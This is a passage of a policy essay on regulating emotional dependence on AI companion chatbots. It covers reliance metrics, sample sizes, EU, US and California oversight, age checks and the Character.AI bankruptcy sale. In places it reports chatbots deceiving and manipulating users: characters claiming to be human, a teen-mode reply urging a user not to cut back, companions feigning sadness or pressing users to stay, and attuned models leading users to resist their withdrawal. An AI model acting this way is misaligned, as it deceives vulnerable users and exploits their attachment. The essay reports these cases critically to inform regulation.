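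OpenAI has voluntarily given outsiders some access, working with the MIT Media Lab on the 2025 studies of ChatGPT and wellbeing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT, so there was no earlier measurement to compare with the results.

### Later scores for ChatGPT's replies

Since October 2025, OpenAI has mostly published scores for the model's replies, which are easier to measure than the condition of its users. In its October post, it estimated that an update had cut unsatisfactory replies to signs of emotional reliance by about 80% in live use. Later scores appear in system cards, OpenAI's reports on safety tests of new models. The GPT-5.1 card explains that live measurements show how common a risk is, while offline tests use conversations closer to a worst case. The GPT-5.2 card reports that the model scored better on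 emotional reliance than GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's August system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), describes tests in which a simulated user talks to the model at length and tries to draw out bad replies. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies followed OpenAI's policies, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. The share of replies that broke the policies more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%, though OpenAI calls the two models' results largely comparable.

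That rise could be due to chance, and the card doesn't give the number of replies behind the scores. About 500 independent replies per model would usually be enough to detect a difference this large, but replies within one conversation aren't independent, so the test would need more. OpenAI adds that experiments with live users showed no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance, but it doesn't give the figures, which an auditor would want to see.

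OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. The card warns that such results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in typical use.

A good score also wouldn't show that fewer people had become reliant. Every night for a month, ChatGPT could encourage a lonely user to call a friend, and the user could thank it and come back the next evening. OpenAI has described its work on recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time, but so far that work covers self-harm and harm to others.

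None of these later documents updates the 0.15% figure. If OpenAI announced a rate of 0.20%, outsiders could not tell whether reliance had grown or detection had improved, and the company has warned that future measurements may not be comparable. OpenAI could solve this by running the old and new detection systems on the same week of conversations and publishing both results. It could also report reliance by age, since its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) already breaks down usage by inferred age.

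### How many users a test needs

Return to the company that made its chatbot warmer. To test the update properly, it would give the new version to one random group, leave another group on the old one, and compare the share of each that shows signs of reliance after eight weeks. Suppose the rate is 0.15% with the old version and 0.20% with the new one. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

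*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.0015 and *p*₂ is 0.0020. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions don't differ. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The answer is about 110,000 users in each group, of whom the company would expect to flag about 165 on the old version and 220 on the new one.

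A service with 900 million weekly users could fill both groups with one user in every 4,000, but an outside auditor could hardly recruit the 220,000 people needed. Fang and colleagues' trial ended with 981 people, and at a rate of 0.15% only one or two of them would show the signs. Yet a rise of this size matters, because it would affect another 450,000 of the service's users.

Outside researchers need fewer participants if they study people at higher risk. If 10% of a chatbot's heaviest users showed signs of reliance and an update raised that by a third, to 13.3%, about 1,450 users per group would be enough to detect the change. But the researchers still couldn't decide who gets which version of a commercial chatbot, and they would learn nothing about light users who become heavy ones.

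A regulator could instead make the provider run the test. Before a major update, they would agree on which signs of dependence to count and how long the trial would last, and an auditor would check the random assignment and the analysis. Keeping some users on the old version for eight weeks would expose fewer people to an update that might harm them than the provider's planned release to everyone, which is a reason to run the trial even though some people will object to experimenting on users.

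### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most complete audit system that a chatbot law could borrow. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year these companies must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit, give the auditor access to the relevant data, and publish a version of the results.

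For a chatbot, the assessment would show whether the company had looked for dependence, and the audit would show whether it had looked properly. But an auditor who relies on the company for next year's contract may not check the company's work very closely. Neither the assessment nor the audit requires the company to run an experiment like the one above.

The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. A national regulator decides whether the researchers are independent and can keep the data secure, and the company can ask for changes to the request to protect trade secrets. This is the Act's most promising provision for studying dependence, since logs from several hundred thousand users would provide a large enough sample. The researchers would still need surveys to learn whether those users were worse off.

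The size limit is a serious gap. Novi, the companion app that Ofcom is investigating, had at most 300,000 monthly users in the UK. A chatbot that talks to each user in private may not count as a platform, although one that searches the web might count as a search engine.

### The Commission's findings against TikTok

The European Commission has closed one case about addictive design under the Act. It opened proceedings in April 2024 over a TikTok Lite program that rewarded people for using the app, and closed them that August when TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the program from the EU. A broader case about TikTok's main app, begun in February 2024, is still open. The Commission announced preliminary findings on addictive design in that case two years later. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok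 had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

The Commission also found TikTok's remedies weak because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and changing TikTok's recommendations to users. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

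The Commission issued more preliminary findings in July, about the protection of minors. Its preliminary findings of 6 November concern "rabbit holes", in which TikTok keeps recommending videos about subjects such as sadness or body image to someone who has watched similar ones. The Commission faults both the company's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own assessments. Snap similarly named emotional reliance in its assessment of My AI. The findings against TikTok are not final, and the company can challenge the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

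The Commission's method would suit chatbots fairly well. The Commission drew on internal data and documents, TikTok's answers to its questions, published research and interviews with experts on behavioral addiction. A chatbot's logs also make it easy to see night-time use and how often people open the app, but an auditor would need to know what the conversations were about to distinguish reliance from late-night homework.

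The case about the main app has taken nearly three years so far. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) wants binding design rules instead of quick fixes. For features like autoplay, such rules would spare regulators from proving the same risk again for each company. They would help less with a chatbot's warmth, which, unlike autoplay, nobody can switch off.

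### California's annual reports

California's SB 243 requires much less. From 1 July 2027, companion chatbot operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. They must also describe how they detect and respond to users' suicidal thoughts, and how they stop the chatbot from discussing suicide. The reports may not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

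These reports could show that a company hardly ever refers anyone. But a rise in referrals could mean that more users are in danger, that detection has improved, or that the app has more users. The law doesn't require a company to report how many users it has, so 10,000 referrals could come from an app with 100,000 users or one with 100 million. Someone who has given up seeing friends but never mentions suicide would not appear in the figures.

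### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, especially harm to children. The answers could include the retention experiments that outsiders never see.

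The FTC issued its chatbot orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. For example, the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. It does not appear to have published findings from the chatbot orders yet, and by the time it does, the companies will probably have replaced the models described in their responses.

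The FTC confirmed a further investigation in September 2026, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). It is looking at possible unfair or deceptive practices and could demand information from the companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The investigation could lead to penalties, but the FTC has not said which conduct it is examining, so emotional dependence may not be part of it.

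## Adults, age checks and attachment that users want

An audit of a companion app would find many adults who are attached to a chatbot and don't want a regulator to intervene. The children's code offers little guidance on these users because it is based on the best interests of the child.

### Why adults have no best-interests standard

The phrase comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which section 123 required the Commissioner to consider when writing the code. A child's own wishes count, but the ICO can still ask whether a game's daily streak is good for a child who loves it.

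English law has a best-interests test for adults too, but only for those who lack the mental capacity to make a particular decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise decision alone doesn't prove that they lack it. An adult with capacity who spends every evening with a chatbot instead of friends may be making a mistake, but is legally free to do so.

A regulator can still protect adults through the GDPR's fairness principle or consumer law. But it would have to show that the company treated them unfairly, not just that the relationship was bad for them.

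### Choice, manipulation and vulnerability

Some people think attachment is an adult's own business. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that seeking connection through a companion can be an exercise of autonomy. The connection can also matter a great deal to users. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 101 Replika users on Reddit and found that they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not closer than to a close relative. These respondents were enthusiasts, but they are the kind of users who would lose most from a strict rule. Since no trial has shown that a companion causes lasting dependence, a regulator would struggle to tell them they are wrong.

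A narrower position is to ban only manipulation and allow attachment. A man who chooses an affectionate AI companion hasn't agreed to let it make him feel guilty for going to bed. Supporters can defend this ban without claiming to know what is good for him, because it protects his own choice to leave.

The same reasoning applies to deception. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Phillips asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. A character on Character.AI answered "Yes, I am", and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Pi said it was an AI. These were single exchanges, and some of the characters were playing a part, but a user who sincerely asks should get a true answer.

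It is hard to say where manipulation begins. Teo and colleagues note that a chatbot's human qualities come mainly from language and can arise without anyone designing them. A kind reply may keep a lonely person talking as effectively as a guilt trip. Some adults also ask a chatbot to play a jealous partner, and a code could treat that as their choice, provided the chatbot stops acting jealous when they really want to leave.

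Others argue that some adults are as vulnerable as children. De Freitas and colleagues cite a description of typical Replika users that includes people who are bereaved or have few offline friends. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which dependent users felt that their Replika had needs of its own that they had to look after. Users who feel that way may find it hard to leave, even though they are free to.

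A code can't list vulnerable adults the way the children's code lists age groups. Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities", which develop during the relationship with the chatbot and can't be fully specified beforehand. A woman could sign up in good spirits in January and be vulnerable by April. To notice the change, the company would have to monitor everyone's conversations, and many adults would object to that more than to an occasional plea from the chatbot to stay.

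The ban on manipulation seems the best basis for binding rules about adults, because it protects vulnerable people without anyone having to identify them. For example, a rule against pressing users to stay would help a grieving widower and barely inconvenience a contented user.

### Defaults that an adult can change

A code could set a cautious default for features that many adults want, such as expressed affection, and let an informed adult change it. The Social AI Design Code behind the EUDAIMONIA benchmark works this way. ARI's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes a default without a humanlike persona for young users, and a version for adults could let them turn the persona on.

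Such a default would be most useful on a general assistant, where someone can drift from asking about a spreadsheet to confiding about a divorce, because the switch would require them to make that change deliberately.

The obvious objection is that dependent users, distressed that the chatbot has become less warm, will quickly change the setting. The default would then remain in place for users who hardly care about the change, and they least need its protection.

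That is a good reason not to rely on defaults to help people who are already dependent. A default might still prevent some attachments from forming, and the switch could be made harder to use on impulse, for example by delaying requests for more warmth until the next day while applying requests for less warmth immediately. The code could also forbid the chatbot from suggesting more warmth, since a lonely user would find the suggestion hard to refuse.

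A code might divide the conduct like this:

| Conduct | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a user who wants to leave | Barred | Barred |
| Claiming to be human when sincerely asked | Barred | Barred |
| "I miss you" notifications | Barred | Off until the user turns them on |
| Expressing affection | Barred | Off by default on assistants, on in apps sold as companions |
| Romantic role-play | Barred | Off until the user asks for it |

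A company must tell adults from children to follow the rules on notifications, affection and role-play, but it can follow the rules on leaving and on claiming to be human without knowing anyone's age.

### How providers estimate age

A service can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children. Adults lose little when the protection is a private profile, but much more when it removes a companion's affection. A rule that restricts affectionate features only for minors depends on age assurance, but *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that laws on the subject, including the children's code, set no acceptable error rate.

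ChatGPT is the best-documented example. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that a model would estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses it. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds that the system may also use the general topics a person discusses. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company, to verify their age.

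Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed accounts that its system classes as under 18 in ChatGPT for Teens. In that version, the chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). OpenAI has adopted much of what a dependence code might require, but a teenager benefits only if the system identifies them as under 18.

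The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the age-check system mistook minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that error rate would leave some 12 million minors in the adult version.

OpenAI could identify more minors by having the system classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode without giving a rate. If the system wrongly classified 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million adult weekly users as minors, 40 million adults would be in teen mode. With 88 million actual minors also there, adults would make up nearly a third of teen-mode users.

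Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy group, got even less encouraging results from a week-long test using adult accounts. Its testers sent about 1,000 messages that suggested they were teenagers, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote repeatedly that they were 13. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the accounts stayed in the adult version of ChatGPT. A week may be too short for a system that looks at patterns over time. But OpenAI has promised a safer experience whenever it is unsure of a user's age, and it should at least be unsure when a user claims to be 13.

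Even in teen mode, answers about friendship were no better than before the launch. When a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Face scans also make errors. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the best algorithms of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by an average of three to five years, so a 16-year-old could easily pass for 19. The age-check company Yoti gives a figure of 99.3% for users aged 13 to 17, which sounds much better but means little without the age threshold used, because it is far easier to tell that a 15-year-old is under 25 than that a 17-year-old is under 18. A higher threshold catches more children but means more young adults have to show ID.

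### What age checks cost in privacy

OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate from Persona, which deletes the user's selfie or ID within seven days. This limits the privacy risk of the check, although *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* argues that people shouldn't regard handing over biometric data as privacy-friendly at all.

Age prediction is less visible, but it affects everyone who hasn't verified their age. On a companion app, it could mean analyzing an adult's private conversations to judge whether they sound like a child's. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) proposes such a method but warns of privacy and misuse risks. It recommends that companies not base high-stakes automated decisions on the result alone, and that they let users appeal.

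Children blocked by age checks may also go elsewhere. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) points out that after age checks reached pornography sites, some users hid their location or moved to sites that ignored the law. A teenager blocked from a mainstream companion app could similarly turn to an offshore one, or run an open model at home with no safeguards. This is another argument for putting as much protection as possible into rules that apply at every age.

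### The criticism that chatbot laws copy social media laws

The most detailed case against the current bills is Ambrose (2026), *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published in August by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Ambrose argues that legislators are reusing methods that already failed on social media, including universal age checks, bans, time limits and warning labels. She says "addiction" is not an accurate medical term for chatbot use, and warns that vague duties to prevent harm will lead companies to block helpful conversations about subjects such as mental health.

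ITIF would rather have parents flag a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for this flag, so they wouldn't need to collect more data. ITIF also favors parental controls, crisis referrals and more research.

Supporters of regulation draw a different lesson from social media. JCOTS observes that policy lagged while the platforms came to dominate the market, and that legislators must weigh the risk of inaction against the risk of untested rules. The psychologist Prinstein (2025) told a US Senate committee that research on adolescent development already justifies action without waiting for long-term studies. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* adds that health bodies issued recommendations about screens while scientists were still debating the evidence. ARI agrees with ITIF that the social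 media playbook is insufficient, but concludes that chatbots need a new kind of safeguard.

ITIF is largely right about time limits and labels, which do little about a short nightly conversation with a chatbot that the user knows is artificial. The device flag is also a good idea because it would spare adults a face scan, although it would miss children whose parents never set it or who borrow someone else's phone.

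The report is weaker on the chatbot's own conduct. Ambrose defends sycophancy partly by arguing that users prefer it, even when the advice is bad. But users' enjoyment of flattery doesn't show that it is good for them. She also accepts that a companion that becomes "sad" when a user fails to log in is a negative use of rewards, yet she would rely on parental controls to address it. Those can't help an adult, or a child whose parents don't know about the companion. A direct ban on feigned sadness would not require a theory of addiction or an age check.

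Her wish to exempt general assistants from rules on attachment runs into a different problem, because people grow attached to those as well.

### When a company cuts off an attachment

After Italy's emergency order against Replika in February 2023, the app's owner, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, without notice. Roughly half of Replika's users had made their companion a romantic partner, and it now replied "let's change the subject" when they flirted.

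De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. There was no similar shift towards negativity in the same weeks of 2022. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. If those shares cover all the posts, that is about 4 posts before the change and 63 after.

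The timing is good evidence that the change distressed users. It can't show how long the distress lasted, or how many users were affected, because upset people post more. Seven weeks after the order, Luka let users who had joined before February restore their old companion.

OpenAI had a similar experience with a general assistant in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most ChatGPT users and people protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Many objected to the lack of choice, and one user compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they don't show how common these feelings were among ChatGPT users.

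OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an older option. In early 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the model in February, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a larger study of the movement, found that users also discussed notice periods, how quickly models were retired and whether the replacements were ready.

Character.AI ended minors' access more gradually. In October 2025 it gave under-18s about four weeks' notice that it would close open-ended chat to them by 25 November. In the meantime it limited them to two hours a day, with further reductions to follow. No published study seems to have tested whether this made the loss easier.

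### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its platform up for sale, including the conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that about 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors. The data also included risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

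The initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Its $10 million offer placed no privacy limits on its use of the data. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a judge made Character.AI name the investment firm behind the bid, Octave Advisors.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They argued that state law barred the sale of minors' chats and other sensitive data, and that a buyer must keep the safeguards required by companion chatbot laws. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew whether the company had lawfully collected the data used to build its models. He recalled that a Character.AI "therapist" had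 promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the deal transfers adults' chats with the platform so that adults can keep their characters and histories, but it does not transfer minors' accounts or data. The sale needed court approval, and the court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

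Excluding minors' data was clearly right. Deleting adults' chats would protect their secrets but might destroy a companion they love, while transferring the chats in the sale would give those secrets to a company the users never chose. The fairest solution would be to ask each user before transferring their chats and let them download their history either way.

### Whether a code should govern endings

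The children's code never had to deal with this, because people don't grieve when a location setting changes. When the ICO persuades a platform to change a default, children are safer the same day. But correcting an AI companion's design can itself hurt users, and a dependence code would require many corrections. The code should therefore include rules on how a company changes or ends a user's relationship with a companion.

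Namvarpour and colleagues call "healthy exit" the remaining governance problem, and describe proposals for notice, support during the transition and portable histories. A code could turn these into checkable duties, such as a working download of the user's chats and 30 days' notice before a company removes a companion or substantially alters its personality. It could also bar the character from pleading for its life during that month or offering a reprieve in return for a subscription.

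The main objection is that attached users could delay changes that make a chatbot safer. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. A code that gave users a right to keep the old version would make this problem much worse. A code should instead give them time and information but no veto, and let a company act at once when a model is encouraging self-harm. The company could still explain the change and offer support afterwards.

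There is also no good evidence yet that notice reduces distress, and a month of waiting might prolong it. Large providers retire models regularly, so a regulator could ask them to compare different notice periods.

Bankruptcy needs separate treatment because a company that has run out of money can't pay to shut its service down carefully. A code could require every companion provider to write a closure plan before launch, covering who will run the service during the notice period and what will happen to the chats. As with other process rules, providers might write the plan but not carry it out. For the plan to be effective, the law would also have to bind whoever buys the company.
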